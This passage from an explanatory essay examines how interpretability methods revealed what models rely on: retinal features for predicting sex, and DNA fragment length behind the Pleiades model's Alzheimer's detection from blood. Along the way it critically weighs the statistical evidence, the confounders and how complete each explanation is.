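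The five surviving features also explain little of the separation. If they were all independent, they would together give an AUC of about 0.65. The true figure is probably lower, because three of them describe the extent of the same vessel network.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes. Shown one man's eye and one woman's, the ophthalmologists picked the man's 51.6% of the time before the training and 65.9% afterwards. People with no medical expertise improved just as much. Accuracy on such pairs measures the same thing as an AUC, so these results can be compared directly with the network's 0.66 and 0.73.

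The researchers consider this consistent with people having adopted all the knowledge drawn from the network. But people and the network could reach similar AUCs using different features, and the study did not compare their answers photograph by photograph. People could also have learned other cues from the 50 practice pairs in the training, which had the right answer highlighted. A control group that saw the practice pairs but not the descriptions would have shown how much the named features contributed.

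The list of features may also depend on who is in the sample. Delavari and colleagues later found that in eyes with diabetic retinopathy, saliency maps mostly highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men.

### Alzheimer's disease in blood samples

Explaining how a model detects a disease might reveal something about the disease, whereas identifying sex from a retina has no medical use. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* introduced Pleiades, a model of human DNA from the company Prima Mente. It reads the DNA sequence together with *methylation*, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and a classifier built on Pleiades' embeddings of these fragments can detect Alzheimer's disease. According to Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 127*, the developers acknowledged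 that they could not easily tell which biological mechanisms were involved.

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* offered an answer. The data came from 81 people in Oxford, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting models, proceeded as follows:

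1. Train probes on Pleiades' last layer. They could read a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its place in the genome less well.
2. Train an SAE on the same layer and use gradient attribution to find the features that matter for diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
3. Describe fragment length in ways a person can understand. Seven statistics, such as the median length, in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidate measures.
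4. Resample the training data 100 times and keep the measures selected at least 90 times. This left 11.
5. Combine the 11 measures by logistic regression and test the result on 25 people from another cohort, called OPTIMA.

The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's, but fragment length is also a plausible signal. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 DNA letters wrap around each spool, or 167 including the stretch that links it to the next, and DNA fragments in the blood often have these lengths. An unusual number of shorter fragments may indicate that cells package their DNA abnormally. Researchers already use fragment lengths to detect cancer.

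#### How well the simple classifier works

Replacing a complex model with a simpler one that does the same job is called *distillation*. Goodfire also built simple classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. These are the results for the 25 people:

| Measures used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
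| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The test on new people was essential because, with 2,478 irrelevant measures, two or three would differ between patients and controls at a p-value below 0.001 by chance. Resampling gives little protection against this, because every resample draws on the same 81 people and tends to repeat the same chance differences. The result for fragment length held up in the new test, but only narrowly, since its interval begins at 0.56. The evidence that fragment length works better than methylation is also weak. The difference of 0.23 is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent.

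#### How complete the explanation is

The full model's AUC was 0.82 in its preprint, according to Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146*. The trade publication GEN reports an 89% "success rate" for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, without naming the measure. If we take the AUCs of 0.78 for fragment length and 0.82 for the full model at face value, fragment length accounts for about 70% of the squared separation. But the ends of the interval for 0.78 correspond to shares of about 3% and more than 300%, so the data hardly constrain this estimate. The combined classifier's 0.84 also doesn't show that it has captured everything in the full model, because the full model was scored on different people.

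Goodfire does not report how Pleiades performed on the 25 people or whether it and the simple classifier made the same mistakes. This matters because Goodfire selected the 11 measures for how well they separated patients from controls, not for how well they reproduced Pleiades' scores, so the simple classifier could have found a different signal. The attribution to nine SAE features is more direct evidence that Pleiades uses fragment length. Ablating those features and measuring how far the AUC fell would be a stronger test.

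#### Disease or confounder?

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or correlate with a confounder, and that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism. For example, if patients' blood stood longer than controls' before processing, more blood cells might break down and change the mix of fragment lengths. Goodfire reduced this risk by ranking each statistic across the regions within each person, which cancels any change that affects all regions equally but not one that affects some regions more than others.

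Success in a second cohort makes a quirk of the Oxford samples a less likely explanation, but both cohorts could share a confounder, such as a drug that Alzheimer's patients often take. Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease. The AUC was 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62), so the classifier does not seem to detect neurodegeneration in general. But a confounder specific to Alzheimer's patients would produce the same result.

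The account comes from the companies involved, in a customer story Goodfire published about Prima Mente, which built the model. Goodfire calls its contribution "hypothesis triage", which fairly describes what the evidence supports. The analysis narrowed a very large number of possible signals to one that researchers can measure directly, and tests in larger cohorts are under way.
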